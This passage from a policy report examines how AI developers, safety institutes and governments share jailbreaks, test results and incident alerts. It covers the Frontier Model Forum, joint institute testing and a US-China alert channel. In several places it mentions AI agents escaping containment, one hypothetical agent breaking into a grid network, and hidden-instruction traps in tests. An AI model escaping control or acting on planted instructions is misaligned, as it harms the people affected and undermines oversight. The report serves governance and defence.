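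The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* says that representatives of the members sit on the Forum's board and that the members' fees pay for its work. The Forum has a policy against lobbying. When it launched, its *Our purpose* promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". A 2024 version of *Our mission* still said a global advisory board would inform the Forum's work, but the current version does not mention one.

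### What the agreement covers

The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes voluntary sharing in three categories, restricted to members.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways round a model's safeguards |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate a model, their methods, and technical signs of an attack |
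| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help build a biological weapon, hack into networks or act autonomously |

None of the categories is specifically for incidents. OpenAI could probably have shared details of the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of its models' hacking ability or autonomy, but the agreement did not require it to. The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

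The Forum has some features of a hub. It maintains a private channel for its members and supplies what it calls the legal and technical infrastructure. Before the agreement, its staff alerted researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models. Those warnings concerned material already public, so they are weak evidence of how the Forum handles confidential information.

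The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* does not include the agreement. The Forum's public descriptions leave out whether its staff read each record, whether Google can send a warning to Microsoft but not to Meta, and what happens to a member that misuses a warning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether suppliers have originator control or how far the exchange is peer-to-peer.

With only six members, a central body replaces few pairwise agreements. The Forum is more useful because it gives members common terms for sharing information that their lawyers have already approved. If it closed, engineers at the six companies could still call each other, but their lawyers might advise against it.

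### A record without numbers

The Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared information in the agreed categories. Its *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and says they helped companies make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

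This account comes from the organisation that runs the exchange and contains no figures, so readers cannot tell from it how many items members shared, how many of the six contributed, or how many safeguards they repaired as a result. The exchange could depend on one supplier, as CISA's feed did, without outsiders noticing. Publishing annual totals for each category, and the typical time between a warning and a fix, would reveal few trade secrets.

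Outsiders can examine one recent product of the members' cooperation. In November 2026 the Forum published a scale for rating jailbreaks that help people hack, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors combine scores for four things:

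- how much ability the jailbreak adds;
- how wide a range of abilities it unlocks;
- how easily someone can use it;
- how easily someone can discover it.

On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak that yields only a harmless script would rate lower than one that reliably produces working attacks. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December. A common scale might have been useful in June, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Anthropic's models was. The government may still want its own assessors, because the companies wrote the scale used to rate jailbreaks of their own models.

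### The campaign against copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors in order to detect "adversarial distillation". To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities but not its safeguards. Distillation has many legitimate uses, and companies often distil their own models. The American companies object to competitors distilling their models on a large scale in breach of their terms of service.

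Suppose a Chinese lab opens hundreds of accounts with each of three American companies. Each company sees only the accounts on its own service, which may look like those of ordinary customers. If the companies shared data, they might discover that the accounts use the same networks and send the same questions. Just Security cites a think tank's list of data they could usefully exchange, including signs that accounts are connected and "hashed prompts", which are codes computed from the text of a prompt. Two companies can compare these codes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the wording.

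Meserole testified that copied models are a security risk. Hackers working for a foreign state could use one against American targets, and if the copy's developer released it openly, anyone could run it without the original company's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model when developing Kimi K3.

According to Just Security, Meserole also told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller change in how far openly released models trail closed ones in hacking ability, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Neither comparison shows how much of the change came from distillation, since developers also catch up through their own research.

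The companies also have a commercial interest, because a cheap copy takes away customers. According to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Forum's original purpose was safety research, but it has since become a channel for coordinated action against Chinese rivals. Some American politicians also describe the issue as one of competition. Senator Jim Banks, promoting a bill to protect such cooperation, said it would help the country "maintain our competitive edge" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

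Both readings are reasonable, because the same list of suspicious accounts can protect a company's revenue and slow the spread of hacking tools. However, a breach of the terms of service is a poor test of danger. A French startup that copied a model to build a cheap customer-service bot would breach them without threatening anyone's security. The Forum could limit this sharing to models with dangerous abilities, which would fit its stated focus on large-scale risks to public safety. It would still have trouble persuading Chinese developers to send it warnings about their own failures.

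### What competitors may tell each other

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals. It does not generally prevent one AI company from telling another about a jailbreak. Legal trouble is more likely if the companies discuss prices or launch dates, or agree on what to do next. If two of them agreed to delay their new models until they had fixed the jailbreak, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output. Courts can condemn some such agreements without examining their effects. For others, they weigh the effects on competition, and Just Security warns that public safety arguments do not fare well in that analysis.

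The uncertainty makes companies cautious. Their lawyers may need to review the facts of each exchange, and researchers with urgent findings may not bother to ask. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion, but the answer often takes months.

The Forum says it worked with its members' lawyers to define a narrow scope for the agreement and establish legal protections. It also says its infrastructure ensures antitrust compliance, but it has not explained how. For example, a central body could remove prices and launch dates from a record before passing it on, but the Forum's published descriptions do not mention such a check.

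The members still have doubts despite the agreement. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying they took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. This suggests that the cooperation Bloomberg reported was quite limited. Treating the two differently makes legal sense, because a company that receives a list of suspicious accounts can decide for itself whether to close them, while an agreement by all six to refuse the same customer could look like a boycott.

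Cybersecurity companies had similar worries a decade earlier. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. That statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, so Congress included an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

Banks and Senator Adam Schiff proposed a separate exemption for AI in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about listed AI security risks if they did so in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. The list includes AI that substantially reduces its developer's ability to monitor or contain it, so the bill would cover many control incidents that the 2015 Act misses. Recipients would need internal controls to limit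 other uses of the information. In court, a company would have to prove that it met the conditions.

The bill would not let companies use threat sharing as a pretext for price-fixing, boycotts or exchanging price information. It would let them coordinate a delay in releasing a model if they first notified the Department of Justice in writing. That is a much larger concession than letting them exchange jailbreaks, since a delay agreed for safety could also protect the companies' profits. The government could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their case for it or if it would probably increase the risks.

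Just Security's article calls abuse of the exemption highly unlikely, but its authors' organisation advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption to larger legislation, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Even if Congress passed an exemption, it would not determine what European competition law allows.

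### Candour and control

The best argument for an exchange run by its members is that companies will tell it things they would hide from a regulator. NASA's hub for pilots relies on similar trust, but NASA is independent of the airlines and publishes the edited reports. Companies have joined the Forum, an exchange they control, but it has not yet shown that they report embarrassing failures to it.

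Control by members is normal for this kind of body. Banks fund FS-ISAC, for example, and nobody expects it to regulate them. The Forum becomes a problem mainly if governments treat membership as proof that a company is safe, or postpone their own reporting rules because a private channel exists. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be quicker than creating new institutions. That may be true, but the same reasoning supports relying on the Forum instead of the planned AI-ISAC.

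Many advocacy groups reject self-regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a September letter to the Senate in which Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other signatories complain that AI companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The signatories want the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. These demands are compatible with a private exchange. The government could require companies to report serious incidents to a regulator, and they could still send each other technical warnings through the Forum.

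A newer plan would give some of the Forum's members more influence over the rules. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to reporting by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body would set standards for safety testing, incident reporting and auditor certification.

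The Chinese financial journalist 李 writes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some people in the industry fear the new body could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) notes in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* that private standards are common elsewhere, including in construction. The greater danger here is that three companies could decide which incidents should be reported while helping to run the channel that carries confidential warnings. Giving governments, smaller developers and independent researchers seats on the new body's board would reduce that danger without opening the Forum's private files to them.

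### What outsiders can obtain

| Outsider | What it can get now | What the Forum has offered |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Public reports and testimony, plus information from developers' own voluntary channels with the US AI institute | Further secure channels "as needed" |
| Other governments | Public reports, and whatever they arrange with each developer | The same, with no country named |
| Smaller developers | Public reports and the jailbreak scale | A trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies |
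| Foreign developers | The same public material | Membership if they meet the criteria, or a place in the trial |

The Forum announced plans for the trial and the further channels in February 2026. In *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum says its founding mandate was to connect industry with civil society and government, so an exchange limited to six companies is only part of what it set out to build.

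The Japanese lab whose agent escaped through a flaw in shared testing software would get little help from the current arrangement. It could email the six members, but they would not have to reply. If one of them had found the flaw first, the other five might have received a warning months before anyone in Japan did. Admitting foreign labs would raise another legal question, because American export controls can restrict technical information as well as goods. Meserole has asked the government to clarify what companies may share under those controls and under antitrust law.

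## Sharing test results between AI institutes and developers

Ten governments belong to a network of AI institutes, which is separate from the companies' exchange at the Frontier Model Forum. So far the institutes have used the network mainly to work out how to test models. An institute that wants to test an unreleased model makes its own agreement with the developer, and other countries may learn the result only if the institute publishes it.

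### Why a score is not enough

Unlike incident reports, which stay useful however many people read them, test questions lose their value once a developer has trained a model on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the AI institute inside Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends publishing only part of a question set. A model that does much better on the published part than on the withheld part has probably been trained on the published questions. Evaluators disagree about how much to withhold. The post argues for withholding a large part, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

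Test records can also help people do harm, so ISED suggests giving the public enough detail to understand a result, giving trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes more, and giving the developer whatever it needs to fix the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also proposes three tiers, for information that is made public, shared with trusted networks of experts, or kept private. But ISED would share openly by default and make deliberate exceptions, whereas the Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that it would do no harm. An institute and a developer that follow different approaches could disagree about who should see the same test log, so they should agree on this before the test begins.

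Even a harmless score can mislead a government that knows the model's name but not its exact version, because versions can perform differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

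Chance might explain that difference. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 60 per cent for the early version and about 31 to 83 per cent for the later one. However, the later version also solved a second range that no earlier model had solved.

Test results also depend on how much computing the model uses. In its report on the early version, UK AISI plotted each model's progress against the number of tokens (small chunks of text) it had processed, up to 100 million. An institute that stopped the same test at 10 million tokens could accurately report weaker hacking ability. A useful record therefore needs to include the model's version and settings, its tools and token budget, the number of attempts, the grading method, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

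### The institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", and the announcement emphasises measurement and public trust in AI. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

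Korea AISI notes that the network had no settled chair between the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and July 2025. The network still published its largest joint test that July. A peer network can apparently keep working for several months without a settled chair, at least while its members' technical staff know each other and have a project to finish.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that software grades, and explains how to choose a test, run it and find errors in it. The guide advises evaluators who compare models to grade them all in the same way, but not always to give them the same instructions, because instructions that suit one model may make another look less capable than it is.

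The guide leaves out tests of agents, of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, as well as the interpretation of results. It therefore offers little direct help with the control incidents of 2026. Members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The United States has considerable influence on these methods. The guide builds on a draft from the US standards institute, NIST, which says that the preliminary consensus at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego reflected many of its own centre's efforts. This influence is far from control, since members can ignore the guide and many use testing software from Britain or Singapore. It would matter more if the network began to judge models, because most of the leading developers are also based in the United States.

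### What the joint tests found

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four, under code names |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks, hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
| Languages | 14, for the knowledge test | Ten | Nine |
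| Who ran the tests | The US, the UK and Singapore | Singapore (languages) and the UK (hacking), with partial repeats by Australia and Japan | Singapore (fraud and leaks); the UK, the EU and Australia (hacking); variations by France and South Korea |

The first exercise showed how much results can differ because of method alone. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how three institutes gave the same open model the same maths problems. Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent, the UK's 94.8 and the US's 96.4. The institutes then exchanged their code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to pick out the final number. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

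The gap was larger on the reading test, where the UK recorded a score of 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The US institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions. The three governments could each have published a different but correct score for the same model.

The institutes found the cause easily because the model and the questions were public, so they could show each other everything. If the model had been unreleased, each institute might have needed the developer's permission to send its logs abroad, and the error in Singapore's score could have lasted much longer.

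Before the second exercise, the members translated 6,000 prompts and agreed on common software for the hacking tests. This saved time later, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). France also gave the UK 13,000 prompts from an internal test to run, so members can share questions without publishing them. An AI model graded the answers to the language tests. People then checked its grades in the languages they knew and found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

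The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. Every member except the United States took part, although the hacking tests used code that the US centre had created. In the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, and others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that the larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one in about 23 per cent. Each agent did each task only once per language, so differences of a few percentage points between languages mean little.

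Two other models graded the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent, usually because the models were too lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute has far less computing power than Britain's, but unlike the richer institutes, it can supply the Kiswahili speakers needed to check results in that language. Its staff also wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise.

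In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 challenges, changing one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents this as a technical contribution by the regulator that enforces the EU's rules on such models. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly raised the score. The choice of challenges affected it most.

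The published accounts of this part contradict each other on one point. Seah and colleagues write that "Model E" did worse at higher temperature settings, which make a model's choice of words more random, and that "Model F" was not affected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports the reverse. The full report is probably right, since it repeats the finding and offers an explanation. The institutes hid the models' real names, which makes it easier to publish results without embarrassing a developer but prevents outsiders from rerunning the test to check them.

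### Testing before release

Testing whether a model is safe to release, which none of the joint exercises was meant to do, needs the developer's cooperation. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported in 2024 that eight large developers had agreed at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England to let the UK institute check their models before launch, but that the institute then had trouble getting access. In August 2024, the US institute announced an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic.

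The UK and the US also agreed to share information and develop tests together. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Joint testing spares a developer from answering two sets of similar requests and lets each institute check the other's work while there is still time to correct it.

Other institutes have started with domestic developers. Canada's institute has a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian company Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. If every institute did this, they would form a network of national hubs, but the hubs would hold very unequal data. Kenya has no leading developer to sign with, so its institute depends on what others choose to share.

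Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes would benefit from sharing some types of information with the network, while withholding others and deciding on the rest case by case. Sorting information in advance is sensible because an institute that considers every request from scratch will probably refuse most of them.

The developer would also need to accept the sorting. If access is voluntary and the UK passes a result to nine other governments without permission, the developer can refuse the next test. A testing agreement could avoid this by keeping the details under originator control and giving standing permission to share a short summary. For instance, the developer might agree that every member may learn that a model has passed a certain level of hacking ability, while the transcripts stay in London.

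### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Developers can also test each other's models without a government's involvement. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests.

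The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in OpenAI's tests for invented facts. AI CERTs, a certification company, adds that OpenAI's models made confident errors more often. It isn't obvious which behaviour is better, since a model that refuses most questions rarely misleads anyone but isn't much use. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while o3 compared well with Claude.

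Each company withheld its model weights and anything it had not yet released. They accessed each other's models through the interfaces that paying developers use, which made the exercise fairly easy to arrange. It also limited what the exercise could reveal, because testers who can only send questions and read answers will miss things they might find with access to a model's internal workings.

The exchange also exposed each company's tests, because the other company could record the questions sent to its interface. Each had to trust a competitor not to train on them. The scores also did not compare the models fairly, because a developer has usually spent months improving its own models against its own tests. The exercise was more useful for finding weaknesses that a company had not thought to look for.

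### Publishing the result

A published report also reaches countries that have no AI institute. On 1 December 2026, the UK institute reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which simulates a company network with stronger security than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network.

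Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence, but is also consistent with a true success rate of about 76 per cent under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the models, because UK AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the warning about safeguards in its abstract, so people who read only the abstract will see it.

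The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the institute's ranges, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. A hospital in Brazil could act on that advice the same day as one in Britain. If the result had gone only to the network's members, the Brazilian hospital would have had to wait for someone to approve sharing it.

Published results can still be incomplete. The December report covers one company's models, and the institute says only that it expects to test other developers' models in the future. Until then, readers might conclude that OpenAI's models are the most dangerous, when they may just be the ones the institute has tested. This could also discourage developers from cooperating, because only those that agree to testing risk alarming headlines. The institute could reduce the problem by publishing results for several developers together, or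 by listing the companies that have declined a test.

### Keeping both the questions and the model secret

Testing an AI model usually requires the institute or the developer to reveal confidential information. If the institute sends its test questions through the developer's interface, the developer can read them. If the developer instead gives the institute its model weights, a spy or careless employee at the institute could leak a product worth billions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good test must protect both sides, and finds that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting the tester.

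A secure hardware enclave is one way to do this. It is a sealed area of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted, so even the owner of the machine cannot read them. Suppose the UK institute wants to put secret biology questions to an unreleased American model. The test could work like this:

1. The two sides write and inspect a short program that will put the questions to the model, grade the answers and output only an overall score.
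2. They load the program into the enclave. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of it, which each side compares with the version it approved.
3. The institute sends its questions and the developer sends its model weights, both encrypted. Each releases its key only to an enclave with the right fingerprint.
4. The program runs the test, sends both sides the score and erases everything else.

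| Method | What the developer can see | What the tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to the developer's interface | The questions and answers | The answers |
| Weights sent to the tester | Whatever the tester reports | The whole model, the questions and answers |
| Enclave | The score | The score |

The score alone may not be enough to reveal an error. In the first joint exercise, three institutes found the error in Singapore's result of 89.9 per cent only by reading the model's answers. They would have missed it if the test had run inside an enclave that reveals only a total. The two sides could let the program release a small random sample of answers, but on a biology test the institute may want to keep those secret. Practising beforehand with harmless questions and a public model would catch many errors more safely.

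Both sides also have to trust the company that made the chip, because a flaw in its design could expose both the questions and the weights. The largest models need many chips working as one, which makes the enclave harder to build. Testing agents is harder still, because their tools and the simulated network they act on would also have to be inside the enclave. The fingerprint of the program doesn't prove that the developer supplied the right model. The institute would need a separate fingerprint of the weights, and a way to check it against the model that customers later use.

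Enclaves therefore suit repeated tests with fixed questions and simple grading. More exploratory testing probably requires an outside tester to work inside the company. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after several leading companies had called for embedded outside testers. The signatories want these testers to have full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about the access they received. The testers would also examine serious incidents and the company's training practices, which could not be scored in an enclave. But an embedded tester sees the developer's secrets and may have to use its computers, so this method relies on contracts instead of the encryption used in an enclave.

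### What should be kept in one place?

The institutes could put methods, questions and results in a central store. Methods are the easiest to share because the network's guide and much of the software its members use are already public. Anyone can copy them, so losing the central copy would do little damage. A shared library would be most useful if it kept old versions, because an institute that wants to repeat a test from 2025 needs the 2025 code. It should also include instructions for containing the model, so that a partner borrowing a hacking test does not repeat the UK institute's July 2026 incident.

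Each institute should store its own secret test questions rather than add them to a central bank. A central bank would be a tempting target, and one leak could spoil every member's tests at once and give the thief a collection of material on weapons and hacking. ISED suggests that members of the network are well placed to keep hidden question sets. They could publish a list of who has tests on which subjects without revealing the questions. If Kenya's health ministry wanted to know whether a model gives dangerous biological advice, Kenya's institute could ask the UK's to run the test and send back the result, as in a federated query between airlines.

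That arrangement would give the owner of the questions a good deal of power, since it could refuse or delay a request. At least two institutes should therefore keep separate question sets on each serious danger. This costs more, but it also lets the institutes compare results. A model that does well on one set and badly on the other may have seen the first set in training.

Test results suit a mix of hub and peer-to-peer sharing. A central index could list each test's date, model version, method, score and margin of error, with the name of the institute that holds the logs. The entries would be small, and the institute that ran a test would decide which members could see its entry. For unreleased models, it would first need the developer's consent. Before testing a model, Australia's institute could check the index to see whether France's had already tested it and whom to ask for details.

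Researchers could learn even more from the full answers, without receiving copies. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a small example, a competition held at Stanford University from September to November 2026. Participants submitted programs that predicted whether an AI system would answer a question correctly. The organisers ran the programs on recorded answers that they had never released, and returned the scores. An institute could do the same with its own logs, though its staff would have to check that a researcher's program did not also leak the answers.

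Whoever runs the index would also need to correct errors in it. It took three institutes to discover why Singapore's figure of 89.9 per cent was wrong, and other researchers might have cited it by then. Each entry should therefore keep its history, so that anyone who used the old figure can see when and why it changed.

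## The US-China alert proposal and Singapore's reporting pilot

Two plans from the autumn of 2026 would have governments notify other countries of AI incidents, a job that developers had mostly done until then. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for pooling reports of incidents and near misses from many countries.

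### From proposal to agreement

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, reported that Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent presented it as a way to communicate, without the obligations of a treaty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the US kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. China's first official account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the US proposal.

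The two presidents agreed to the channel within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese release, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarised, still called it artificial intelligence. The difference in wording may be harmless, but it is a reason for the two governments to check that they mean the same thing by an "incident".

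Bessent's statements make it hard to tell how far the work had gone. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on 3 October that Bessent still planned to propose the process and thought Beijing would accept it. He may have recorded the interview before the summit, or he may have meant the detailed procedure. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

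Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, but he now said it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that the leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel among the results. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

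| Question about the channel | Public answer by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will it exist? | Yes, both governments have announced it |
| Which incidents will it cover? | "Serious" ones, with no published threshold |
| Who will staff it? | None |
| What must a government do after receiving an alert? | None |

The last three answers come from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had raised the same doubt about the threshold in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and found it unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

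### Whose incident is it?

Bessent has given examples of what he wants the channel to cover. After the September talks, he told the broadcaster CNBC that the two sides would discuss procedures for runaway agents and for non-state actors, including hackers, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Brown reported that he also told the news site Axios the talks had covered biological threats from non-state actors.

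These examples need different senders. When an agent escapes from a test, its developer has the best evidence and can pass it to its own government. When a terrorist group asks a model for help with a pathogen, the first sign may come from an intelligence agency, which will be much less willing to tell a rival how it found out.

Bessent's November speech described alerts about an incident involving the sender's own models. Such alerts work fairly well for a model available only through its developer's service, because the developer can examine the logs. But many Chinese developers release their models openly, so anyone can download and run them. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American bank, the developer and Beijing might both have no record of it. Washington would therefore be able to report more incidents than Beijing, even if both governments were honest.

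One of Bessent's examples shows another problem with the rule. In the same Axios interview, he said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company. A better rule would require whichever government learned of the incident first to alert the other, regardless of who built the model.

### A warning from Washington to Beijing

Suppose an American lab is testing an agent, and the agent breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company. The company's engineers see an intruder using American servers. Officials in Beijing have to decide whether the intrusion is an accident or preparation for sabotage.

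According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. He cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an earlier example of communication between rivals. He also argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

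In this case, a short first message could be useful if it gave the time of the intrusion, the addresses of the servers the agent used, whether the lab had stopped the agent, and a person to call. The engineers could compare the times and addresses with their own logs, so Beijing could check part of the message itself. The lab could keep the agent's chain of thought and most details of the model private.

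The message would give Chinese officials a reason to ask questions before retaliating, even though it would not prove that the American government had nothing to do with the intrusion. It would also let the electricity company shut the agent out. For this to work, someone in Beijing has to be on duty, understand the message and know whom to call at the company. If the channel ends with a diplomat, the message could be held up for a day, much as OpenAI's email was in Canberra.

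The warning also depends on the lab noticing the escape and promptly telling the US government. In October, the White House was still designing a procedure for such reports.

### Is it wise to tell a rival?

The main argument for an alert is that the sender benefits from it too. The United States does not want Beijing to retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered. Both countries also benefit from stopping an agent that is still active, and the victim can often cut off the agent's access faster than the developer can. Bessent's own reason, as Sedensky quotes him, was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

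One objection is that an alert reveals a weakness. A rival that learns how an agent got out of an American lab may look for the same flaw in other labs or learn how capable an unreleased model is. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust between the two governments could hinder progress. Exchanging test methods would be a reasonable start, because a method can be useful even if no results are shared.

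Export controls may also limit what the two sides can send. American controls can cover technical information, and two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their own control list. The ministries say this would still allow normal international exchanges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A short warning with a few server addresses would probably raise fewer legal problems than a full log, but an official with an hour to decide should not have to judge that alone. The governments could agree in advance on a form that both sides' lawyers have cleared.

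A government could also abuse the channel by ordering a cyberattack and then blaming a runaway agent. Lying would carry some risk, because the sender would have to admit where the attack came from and supply details that the victim could check. But a few dubious alerts would make the recipient distrust genuine ones.

Silence is also dangerous because, once a channel exists, officials may assume that any intrusion without an alert is deliberate. They would be wrong if the developer had not yet noticed its agent's escape, and OpenAI may have taken almost eight weeks to notice the escape in Australia. The two governments should therefore agree that the absence of an alert does not prove intent, and that either side can use the channel to ask questions as well as give warnings.

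### A channel run by trade negotiators

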